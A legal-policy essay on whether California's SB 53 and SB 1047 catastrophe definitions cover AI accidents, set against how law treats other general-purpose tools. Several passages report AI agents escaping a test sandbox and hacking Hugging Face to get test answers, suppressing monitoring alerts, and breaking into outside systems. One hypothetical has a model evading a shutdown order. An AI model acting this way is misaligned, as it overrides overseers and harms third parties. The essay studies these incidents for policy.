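If a catastrophe is instead a harm that courts and insurers can't handle in the usual way, the evidence is mixed. Merck's case suggests that private insurance can cover a billion-dollar loss, though Merck had to go to court to collect. The $699 million in dispute on appeal was just under 40% of the company's coverage, which implies total coverage of about $1.75 billion.

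The explosion in West, Texas, suggests that a high dollar threshold doesn't identify the accidents that the usual institutions can't handle. The fertilizer company had $1 million of liability insurance against losses of nearly $250 million, and survivors received more than $16 million in federal disaster assistance. Insurers could have covered the loss, but the company hadn't bought enough insurance, and Texas didn't require a fertilizer store to have any, though it required at least $1.5 million of cover for an amusement ride. A much smaller explosion would also have exceeded the policy, so these institutions can fail well below the thresholds in these laws.

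### Which half of the threshold fits

The objection is fairly accurate about the damage half of the threshold. Within about three years, two American refinery fires each caused more than $500 million in damage, and together they killed two people. A billion dollars in damage is unusual for an industrial accident but common for bad weather. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration counted 27 weather and climate disasters in the United States in 2024 that each caused at least that much. A threshold that only an extraordinary event could reach would have to be higher.

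"Accident-scale" is a poor description of the casualty threshold if it means fifty deaths. Even the worst bus crashes kill about half that number, and decades can pass without a train wreck or factory accident that kills so many. The objection is stronger if serious injuries also count, because a plane crash that kills three people can then reach fifty casualties. If size were the only concern, legislators could answer much of the objection by defining a serious injury and indexing the dollar figure to inflation, without raising either number.

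## Would an ordinary accident involving AI fall under these laws?

An ordinary accident involving AI would usually fall outside SB 53, no matter how many people it hurt or how much it destroyed. The severity threshold is only one of several conditions in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and accidents tend not to meet the condition about what the model did.

Under the statute, the loss must be large enough and a model must also have done one of the listed things in the same incident. Short summaries of the law can hide this. *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, presents the definition as four bullet points joined by "or". One gives the casualty and damage figures, and the other three list the ways a model can cause the harm. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that a billion-dollar fire a model contributed to would meet the definition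 because of its size alone.

### The conditions in SB 53

Under the enacted text, as AGORA reproduces it, a risk is catastrophic only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The model is a frontier model.
2. The risk is foreseeable and material.
3. The developer's handling of the model would materially contribute to the harm.
4. The harm would pass the severity threshold.
5. The harm would arise from a single incident.
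6. The model would follow one of the three harm pathways: help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime, or evasion of human control.
7. No exclusion applies, such as the one for information that is already public.

The frontier-model condition excludes most of the software that runs dangerous machinery today, because a frontier model must be adaptable to many tasks and a train's braking system or a satellite navigation device does only one. The computing total that defines a frontier model includes any later training, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A very capable model can still fall below the threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that, as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less computing power.

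The law doesn't define "material", but the word presumably rules out remote chances. An accident that nobody could have predicted would fail this condition, whatever its size.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, not a catastrophic event. It requires large developers to plan for such risks, and it requires developers to report the harm if one materializes. They don't owe damages under SB 53 when something goes wrong. An accident therefore falls under the definition if a developer should have planned for that kind of event and would have to report it.

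### Four invented cases

The cases below all involve a frontier model and a loss that passes the threshold. The ransomware case comes in two versions.

| Case | Loss | Single incident? | Harm pathway | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus crash on a route planned by a chatbot | 55 people killed or seriously injured | Yes | None | No |
| Refinery fire after a chatbot's bad advice | $1.2 billion | Yes | None | No |
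| Fraud by an unsupervised agent | $1.2 billion | Doubtful | Theft without human oversight | Probably not |
| Ransomware attack by a gang that used a model | $2 billion | Probably | None | No |
| Ransomware attack by an unsupervised agent | $2 billion | Probably | Cyberattack without human oversight | Probably |

In the bus case, a tour company asks a chatbot for a route. The chatbot picks a mountain road closed to heavy vehicles, and the bus goes over the edge. The casualties pass the threshold, but a driver and a dispatcher could both have rejected the route, and giving bad directions isn't murder, assault, extortion or theft.

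If the model drove the bus itself, nobody would be overseeing it, but the crash would still count only if it would have been one of the listed crimes with a person driving. Murder in California requires malice, so a careless driver who kills someone normally commits manslaughter at most, and manslaughter isn't on the list. A court might have to decide what malice means for a model, and SB 53 gives no guidance.

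The refinery fire meets more of the conditions. An engineer asks a chatbot whether a corroded pipe is safe to use for another year. The chatbot wrongly answers that it is, the engineer doesn't check, and the pipe ruptures. The answer arguably contributed materially to the fire, because the engineer would otherwise have replaced the pipe. Developers know that their models sometimes give confident wrong answers, so bad engineering advice is foreseeable. But a developer could argue that the chance of such advice causing a loss this large was too small to be material.

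The case still fails because it fits none of the pathways. The engineer made the decision, and nobody committed a listed crime or built a weapon. If a saboteur had instead asked the model how to release the refinery's toxic acid over the neighborhood, a court might treat the acid as a chemical weapon, and the developer would then have to argue that the model's instructions were already public.

In the fraud case, a company tells an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, to raise money, and then stops watching it. The agent invents an investment fund and takes an average of $6,000 each from 200,000 people over six months, or $1.2 billion in total. The law lists theft by false pretense, and no person was overseeing the agent, but six months of thefts may not count as a single incident. Legislators removed an earlier draft's reference to a "scheme, or course of conduct", so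 a court would probably conclude that they meant to exclude such frauds. If the agent took the same amount from one bank in an afternoon, the definition would cover it.

Suppose a gang uses a model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gang then chooses a group of hospitals and launches the attack itself, causing $2 billion of damage. The attack doesn't fit the pathway, even though the model helped cause the damage, because the gang provided human oversight. It would fit if an AI agent had chosen the hospitals, broken in and demanded payment without human supervision.

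SB 53 leaves out many deliberate attacks as well as accidents, which is odd for a law partly about AI-enabled hacking.

The Assembly committee's explanation of the pathways helps show why the bus and refinery cases don't qualify. The experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 recommended that lawmakers focus on marginal risk, and the committee argued that each pathway describes something that used to require expert knowledge. For example, a search engine could point someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide them through making one. Bad directions and bad maintenance advice don't fit this description, because an old map or a careless consultant could have provided them.

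### The accident that comes closest

One kind of industrial accident would probably fall within the definition. Suppose a chemical plant lets a frontier model run a production line. An operator orders a shutdown, but the model has a production target to meet and finds a way to keep the line going. The line explodes and seriously injures sixty people.

A safety inspector would call this an industrial accident, but it could meet all the conditions if the developer could have foreseen the model's behavior. The model evaded its user's control, and that pathway doesn't require a crime, a weapon or intent to harm.

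The industry objection is right about this case, and legislators seem to have had it in mind, since the law's findings mention malfunctions as well as malicious uses and list loss of control beside hacking and biological attacks. It is harder to tell what counts as evasion, because the law doesn't define the word. A shutdown command lost in a network fault presumably doesn't count and a model disabling the shutdown switch clearly does, but many possible malfunctions fall between the two.

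Smaller, accident-scale harms can also create a duty to report. If the same model ignored the shutdown order and broke one worker's arm, its developer would have 15 days to report the loss of control to the state. But the duty is light. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

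### The same cases under SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered more of these cases. The gang's ransomware attack would probably have counted, because the model only had to give precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and the damage was four times the $500 million threshold. The six-month fraud would probably have counted too, because the bill required only that the model act with "limited" human oversight and didn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

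Even the driverless bus might have qualified under SB 1047, which covered conduct that would be a crime of gross negligence if a person did it. Very bad driving can be such a crime. A court would then have had to decide whether 55 deaths and serious injuries were "mass casualties".

The refinery fire and the accident involving the bus with a human driver could have been covered only by the bill's fourth entry, for other grave harms of comparable severity. A plaintiff could have argued that a $1.2 billion fire is at least as severe as a $500 million cyberattack. But courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it, and the earlier entries in SB 1047 were all weapons, attacks or serious crimes. That reading is better and would have excluded both accidents, but courts might not have adopted it, so Anthropic's request to delete the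 entry was reasonable.

The accident objection was therefore stronger against SB 1047 than it is against SB 53. The cases should have the same outcomes under New York's amended RAISE Act as under SB 53.

### The software industry's objection

The best industry reply is that the other conditions are too loose to separate catastrophes from anything else. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, made this argument against SB 53 in a letter of 21 August 2025 to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It quoted the full definition, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and didn't object to either.

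Its first complaint was that material contribution was "overly broad" and possibly "indeterminable". In the ransomware case, a model might have written a fifth of the gang's code, with another fifth coming from public forums and the rest from the gang's own programmers. Investigators could try to work out afterwards how much the model mattered, but a developer would have to judge its contribution before release, when nobody had yet planned the attack.

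The alliance also objected to the draft's list of "dangerous capabilities", which included being able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". This objection is strong because almost any good coding model could assist in a cyberattack. A model that can find errors in ordinary software can also help a criminal find errors in malicious software. The condition would therefore have done little to narrow the law. For cyberattacks, the definition would have depended mainly on the size of the loss and a loose causal link, which is close to what the accident objection alleges.

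The complaint about material contribution is weaker. Courts regularly decide whether a product or a person's conduct played a substantial part in an injury, and they don't need a precise percentage to do so. SB 53 also lets each large developer set its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, if it publishes its approach and follows it, so the developer doesn't have to guess a regulator's threshold. The complaint is stronger when applied to incident reporting, because a developer may not know within the 15-day deadline whether its model made a material contribution. The alliance asked whether the 15 days would start when a company first suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has happened or has confirmed it.

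### What the September amendments changed

Legislators rewrote the definition on 5 September, two weeks after the letter.

| Part of the definition | Text quoted in the August letter | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Foundation models of large developers | Frontier models |
| Severity threshold | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | No change |
| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
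| What the model must do | Have a dangerous capability that the incident involves | Do one of the listed things in the incident |
| Cyberattacks | Conduct one or assist in one | Carry one out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Commit one with limited human intervention | Commit one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Evade the control of the developer or user | No change |
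| Causal link | Material contribution | No change |

When legislators removed "assist in," they answered the alliance's strongest complaint and also excluded the gang's ransomware attack from the enacted law. They could have kept some assisted attacks covered by requiring expert-level help, as they did for weapons, but they excluded all of them.

Material contribution and the word "evade" both stayed in the law. The vagueness of "evade" matters most here because an accident is most likely to fall under the law through evasion.

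The alliance had raised another problem that the amendments didn't solve. A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, but the law doesn't state whether that harm must itself pass the threshold. Suppose an unsupervised agent launches a cyberattack that could have destroyed $1 billion of property but destroys $10 million before someone stops it. The more natural reading is that the developer doesn't have to report it under this heading, because the catastrophic risk was a risk of the larger loss.

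Legislators also narrowed the list of incidents that developers must report. In August the list included any unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. The alliance pointed out that an employee who briefly gained access through a clerical error, and changed nothing, would have triggered a report. Under the enacted law, developers must report such access only if it results in death or bodily injury. The August list also included a loss of control that damaged property and the first time a model reached a dangerous capability threshold set by its developer, but the enacted law omits both.

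In its September analysis, the Assembly committee still listed the alliance as an opponent but warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association acknowledged improvements but still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. In the letter the committee quoted, they asked legislators to make clear that a developer isn't responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified. The law didn't resolve this complaint either, because it leaves such cases to the test of material contribution. Like the alliance, the three groups didn't ask for higher figures.

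### The break-in at Hugging Face

Real incidents from 2026 can help answer this question. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. They found an unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had reasoned that the platform might hold the answers to their test.

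Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI and outside investigators, including METR, a group that evaluates AI models, made the details public. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

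If the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the attack met nearly every condition in SB 53. It was a single incident. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, so two of the three pathways applied. OpenAI's own use of the models contributed to the attack. OpenAI might dispute that the risk was foreseeable, but the attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

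The attack did too little harm to fall under these laws. Accounts of it mention no deaths or injuries. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion.

The definition excludes the invented refinery fire because it fits no pathway, even though it is large enough. It also excludes the Hugging Face attack, which fits two pathways, because the attack is far too small. A critic who judges the definition by its figures alone would therefore overestimate how much it covers.

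Other incidents in 2026 were small too. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's September review describes one model uploading a malicious package to a public software repository.

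Nonprofit groups described more cases in a lawsuit they filed against five AI companies in November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that agents tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also alleges that an agent bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. These allegations are serious, especially the one about the healthcare database, but none describes fifty casualties or close to a billion dollars in damage. The paywall case might not even be a cyberattack in the ordinary sense.

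### Did anyone have to report it?

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its homeland security division, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A commentary by LawAI, a legal research group, concluded more cautiously that state AI laws "arguably" didn't require OpenAI to disclose the attack. It added that even a mandatory report would have contained very little information.

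If the harm from a catastrophic risk must itself pass the threshold, Snow's conclusion follows easily for the three kinds of reportable incident that require actual harm. It is less obvious for the fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, which doesn't require any injury or damage. The law excludes such deception only when it occurs in a test designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, which isn't the same as testing whether a model would deceive OpenAI.

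So the exclusion probably didn't settle the question. The harder issue is whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI when they escaped. Exploiting a software flaw is more like picking a lock than telling a lie, so the state's position is defensible. A court could still disagree if the agents had hidden what they were doing from OpenAI's monitors.

A later disclosure looks closer to the kind of incident the provision describes. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that in early October OpenAI said agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents used deception to do this, and if the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have had to report it even though nobody was hurt.

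The public can't check whether it did, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES's first yearly summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027. It will combine and anonymize the reports, so it may show how many incidents the office reviewed but not which companies were responsible. It won't count incidents that developers decided they didn't have to report.

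The Hugging Face attack would have been more likely to require a report under the August 2025 draft. That version covered a loss of control that caused any amount of property damage, and the state could have argued that breaking into computer systems damages property. OpenAI could have replied that accessing data isn't obviously damage. Legislators removed the provision while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns, and a year later the state's emergency office had no clear right to a report on the attack, which was carried out by hundreds of AI agents.

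SB 53 did apply to OpenAI in another way. A large developer's safety plan must cover catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes this reporting duty, which applies even if no one is hurt.

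Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that the work wasn't finished. According to the blogger Alex Goryachev, OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. It doesn't cite SB 53. The state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 as an example of an unlawful practice, but neither of the other two laws requires such a breach.

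Neither law sets a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. In *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, Lecher (2026) reports that Bonta argues OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight and misled the public about its precautions. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports.

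The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

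The case partly supports opponents of catastrophe laws, who argued in 2024 that existing law was enough. The state sued within about four months of the attack without needing a special statute. But general laws don't require a developer to report an incident, and Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made this one public. According to the complaint, OpenAI then answered the state's subpoenas mostly with already public material and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

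SB 53 might still matter to a dispute like this one. It forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, and it requires a large developer to follow its published safety plan. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misdescribed its safeguards and broke its internal policies. To make the same case under SB 53, the state wouldn't have to show that anyone had been hurt, but it would have to show that the statements concerned catastrophic risk or that the broken policies were part of the published plan.

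## Are other general-purpose technologies held to such a standard?

California sued OpenAI under laws that apply to every business in the state. Many opponents of SB 1047 wanted AI developers to face only general laws like these. AI models are a general-purpose technology, meaning they have so many uses that their makers can't list them all in advance. Opponents argued that lawmakers don't hold the makers of other general-purpose technologies responsible for what people do with them.

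### The motor in the blender and the bomb

Andrew Ng gave the argument its best-known form in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a June 2024 letter in his newsletter. He distinguished technologies, which have many possible uses, from applications, which are built for a particular need. An electric motor is a technology, and the blenders, dialysis machines and guided bombs that contain one are applications. Ng wrote that if motor makers were liable whenever anyone used a motor harmfully, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. That might stop some bombs, but the public would also lose blenders and dialysis machines.

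Ng thought SB 1047 would do the same to AI. He read the bill to mean that a developer might be liable if someone used its model to cause $500 million of damage, and he said it was "practically impossible for any AI builder to ensure" that no one would.

Ng had already applied the analogy to model size in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, his statement to a US Senate forum in late 2023. He wrote that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but that either could power machinery in a bioweapons lab or steer a nuclear weapon. He argued that governments should therefore regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons, but not motors, and that the computation used to train a model is an equally poor guide to its risk as horsepower is to a motor's. He still wanted stricter rules for applications that reach more people, and he wanted large platforms to disclose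 more about how they work.

Y Combinator made a broader demand for rules "not more burdensome than other technologies have previously enjoyed", quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). It also wanted responsibility for misuse to rest with the people who abuse the tools. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which eight groups signed, objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". a16z said that rules for developers are "effectively non-existent" in the technology industry, where regulation usually starts when a product reaches consumers.

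All of these arguments assume that lawmakers should regulate uses, not tools. That assumption combines a factual claim, that the law already works this way, with a claim about fairness, that a toolmaker can't foresee or control what its customers do.

### What ordinary law requires of a toolmaker

If a badly made motor catches fire inside a blender, the motor's manufacturer can be liable for the damage even though another company built the blender. The difficult cases are those where the motor works properly and somebody misuses it.

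The starting point is negligence. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain, everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty has no minimum number of casualties. Lawyers often illustrate it with a formula from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand, under which it is careless to skip a precaution if

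B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100,000, so a developer should pay for any safeguard that removes the risk and costs less than that. Courts rarely have numbers this precise, but the formula shows that ordinary law already demands more care as the possible loss grows.

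A stranger's crime doesn't automatically excuse the manufacturer. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend of excusing a company only if it couldn't have foreseen the misuse. For example, Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States without immobilizers, devices that stop the engine from starting without the right key. After a wave of thefts, several cities sued the companies, and in 2023 a federal judge in California allowed the cases to go ahead.

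But courts also limit this kind of responsibility. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that car dealers have no duty to check that their customers have valid driving licenses. The rule for component parts is even closer to Ng's example. In O'Neil v. Crane Co. (2012), the California Supreme Court ruled that companies that sold valves and pumps to the Navy weren't liable for asbestos parts that other companies supplied for use with that equipment. The court doubted that manufacturers could insure against the unknown risks of every product that someone might combine with theirs.

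The ruling gives Ng's argument legal support. Ramakrishnan thinks the worry about insurance is, if anything, greater for AI, because a general-purpose model has so many uses. He imagines a model that teaches a novice enough programming to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and thinks it implausible that the developer should pay just for releasing the model. But he cites Ng as an example of the view that developers should face no liability for misuse, and calls that view "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

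The component rule also has exceptions, including one for a maker whose own product contributed substantially to the harm. A motor only moves a guided bomb, and its maker has no part in choosing the target. A model that corrects errors in someone's plan for a biological weapon contributes much more to the harm.

Product liability, which can make even a careful manufacturer pay for a defect, may not apply to AI models. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it comes inside a physical device. This may be changing. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, and the parties later settled.

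No general rule makes a motor manufacturer pay for every harmful use of its motors, and SB 1047 wouldn't have created such a rule for AI. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, analyzed the text as it stood shortly before Ng's letter and found that developers would have been liable only if they failed to take the precautions in the bill. Weil, a law professor, considered this a weakness because he wanted developers to pay for the harm their models caused even when they had been careful.

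Ng's second letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, made the better argument that a developer might adopt safeguards that seem reasonable today and face a jury years later, after opinions about AI have changed. Carmakers and drug companies also face this real danger, so it doesn't show that lawmakers singled out AI.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered Y Combinator and a16z on 1 July 2024 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He quoted Y Combinator's demand for equal treatment and replied that SB 1047 already met it. People harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer for compensation under tort law. SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, and only the attorney general could sue under it. Wiener therefore called its liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than liability under tort law.

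He was right that developers can already be sued. a16z replied that software companies limit their liability through contracts with users. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. For example, a patient in a hospital that loses power after a cyberattack never accepted the terms of service of the model used in the attack.

a16z's reply is better when the loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that carelessly releases an AI sales agent, which then defrauds a customer. Under current negligence law the customer may have no claim against anyone, because the duty of care covers lost money only in narrow circumstances. SB 1047 would have let the state act against some very large frauds of this kind.

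Wiener's claim that the new liability was narrower needs more qualification. Covered developers would have faced liability under SB 1047 in addition to all their existing tort liability. a16z also pointed out that the state could have sought penalties tied to training cost or asked a court to shut a model down, and called these remedies "extraordinary". Wiener wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed. But according to Weil, the earlier text allowed court orders against violations that threatened public safety, and the final bill allowed penalties for a violation that caused a single death.

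Wiener's reply also leaves open why California needed the bill if tort law already covered developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues give several reasons. Victims may never learn that a model was involved. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability for enormous losses because they think full liability would be unfair. And no company can pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little more reason to prevent a loss that would bankrupt it several times over than one that would bankrupt it once. The fertilizer company in West, Texas, faced much smaller losses that still exceeded what it could pay.

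Ramakrishnan adds that lawsuits can discourage a developer from looking for dangers in its own models, because its findings could become evidence against it. This matters less for motors, because anyone can buy one and take it apart. Outsiders usually can't examine the inside of a leading AI model, so the public depends on the developer to investigate, and a duty to test requires the developer to do so.

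### Safety rules that begin with a single death

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who supported the bill, wrote in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that potentially catastrophic AI systems faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers". A year later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the letter, repeated the sandwich-shop comparison in support of SB 53 in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

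The comparison is fair but limited. A California sandwich shop needs a health permit and must pass inspections, and a cosmetologist needs 1,000 hours of training. No comparable rules applied to AI developers in 2024. But more dangerous industries are a better comparison because their safety rules also address disasters.

**Chemical plants.** The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires a risk management plan from any site that holds more than a set weight of a listed chemical. The threshold is 2,500 pounds for chlorine and 1,000 pounds for hydrogen fluoride, the chemical that escaped from the Philadelphia refinery. The operator must model the site's worst possible release and estimate how many people live within range. If even one home is within range, the site doesn't qualify for the least strict of the program's three tiers.

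Federal guidelines classify a dam as having "high hazard potential" if its failure would probably kill at least one person, regardless of the dam's condition. California requires owners of state-supervised dams to prepare an emergency plan with flood maps, unless the dam is in the lowest hazard class.

The Federal Aviation Administration calls an aircraft failure catastrophic if it would kill multiple people, usually with the loss of the plane. Before selling an airliner, the manufacturer must show that such a failure is expected to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

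Building or running a commercial nuclear reactor requires a federal license, regardless of how many people an accident would likely kill. The owner of a large reactor must also carry $500 million of private insurance for each site.

All four sets of rules apply to harms far smaller than fifty deaths, and most impose heavier duties than SB 53. A chemical company sends its plan to a federal agency, and an aircraft manufacturer needs approval to sell its product. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a plan and follow it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends that AI companies borrow from these industries. It credits nuclear rules with preventing the "strategic overlooking" of risks, and aviation with rigorous outside checks.

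A chemical company must certify that its risk management plan is true, accurate and complete, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime. Y Combinator nevertheless claimed that SB 1047's perjury clause created a standard of liability that "no other product in the world suffers from". Legislators removed the clause in August 2024.

Ng could accept nearly all of this. A dam is one use of concrete and an airliner is one use of aluminum, so the rules for them are rules for applications. The FAA certifies jet engines separately from the plane, so an engine maker does need government approval, but only because the engine is going to fly. Russell's comparison has the same weakness, since the health inspector visits the sandwich shop, not the company that made its knives. The comparison shows that lawmakers regulate much smaller dangers than those in SB 53, but not that they regulate general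 tools.

### Tools that lawmakers do regulate

Lawmakers have regulated general tools for more than a century. Before electric motors, steam boilers powered factories of every kind. In March 1905, a boiler explosion and fire killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Two years later the state wrote rules for building boilers, and American engineers followed with a national code. The rules applied whether the boiler powered a shoe factory or a sawmill.

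Boilers also show a problem with Y Combinator's benchmark. Factory owners had by then used steam under light rules for over a century, and thousands of boilers had exploded. Those light rules may have been a mistake, and if so, new technologies have no claim to the same treatment.

Industrial chemicals are a closer parallel, because one chemical can go into thousands of products. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical, and the agency reviews the uses it can reasonably foresee. Reviewing a general input before it reaches the market is more than SB 53 requires. But the Senate committee that worked on the chemical law's 2016 reform said the review wasn't meant to cover intentional misuse, the main focus of SB 1047's weapons and hacking provisions.

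For laws aimed at misuse, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus drew a comparison with explosives, which are useful in mining and demolition but deadly in a bomb. In *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, he noted that governments regulate how companies make explosives and who can buy them, and he asked why AI should get a "free pass" when no other industry does.

The example refutes the claim that lawmakers regulate only uses. But explosives are dangerous in every use, while most uses of a language model are harmless. Wiener's point about tort law also shows that "free pass" was an exaggeration. Marcus was wrong, too, to suggest that Ng opposed essentially all safety rules.

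Most ammonium nitrate goes into fertilizer and mining explosives, but terrorists have used it in bombs. In 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to register its buyers and sellers. The department proposed a rule in 2011 and still hadn't finished it more than a decade later. Regulating a common material because a few people might misuse it proved difficult, which gives the industry's objection some support.

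Dangerous pathogens are easier to regulate because few people need them. A US laboratory must register with the government before keeping anthrax bacteria or any of several dozen other listed agents, and its staff must pass security checks. These rules apply even if the laboratory is only developing a vaccine.

The United States also regulates some motor equipment. It requires a license to export certain motor drives, the electronics that control a motor's speed, to many countries if the drives exceed set limits of frequency and precision. The centrifuges that enrich uranium need motors that spin very fast at a precise speed. A technical limit can be sensible when the dangerous use needs unusual performance, though Ng was right that horsepower is a poor guide to danger.

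Encryption is the best parallel to AI as a general-purpose tool regulated because of possible misuse. Until 1996 the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon, although banks needed the same software to protect their customers. Officials judged the software partly by the length of its secret keys, a technical measure much like the computing threshold for AI models. They greatly relaxed the rules in 2000, after years of complaints that the controls hurt American companies while foreign buyers got strong encryption elsewhere.

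The encryption rules, like the supercomputer controls that a16z cited, show that laws on general tools have precedents but can become outdated. Both covered exports, not development, so they only partly address a16z's complaint that SB 1047 would regulate companies before they released anything.

| Rules | What they cover | Aimed at deliberate misuse? | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-plant plans | A use | No | File a plan with the EPA |
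| Dam classes | A use | No | Prepare for a failure |
| Airliner certification | A use | Mostly not | Prove safety before sale |
| Reactor licensing | A use | Partly | Get a license |
| Boiler codes | A general tool | No | Follow construction rules |
| New industrial chemicals | A general input | No | Notify the EPA and wait for its review |
| Explosives | A narrow input | Yes | Get a license; check buyers |
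| Listed pathogens | A narrow input | Yes | Register; screen staff |
| Encryption exports | A general tool | Yes | Get permission to export |
| SB 53 | A general tool | Partly | Publish a plan and follow it; report incidents |

The industry is right that SB 53 is unusual in regulating such a general tool because of what criminals might do with it. But the law's duties are among the lightest in the table, so being unusual doesn't mean that it places a heavier burden on AI than other technologies carry.

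The claim would be stronger against some newer proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful. Its threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The institute says the same liability rule governs blasting and other ultra-hazardous activities. But that rule applies to the company that sets off the dynamite. Courts typically don't extend it to manufacturers once they have sold a dangerous product, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. The model bill would therefore treat AI developers more harshly than explosives makers.

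### Makers that the law protects

Some manufacturers are largely shielded from liability when others misuse their products. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously relied on it to reject a suit by the Mexican government, which accused gun companies of aiding illegal sales to drug cartels.

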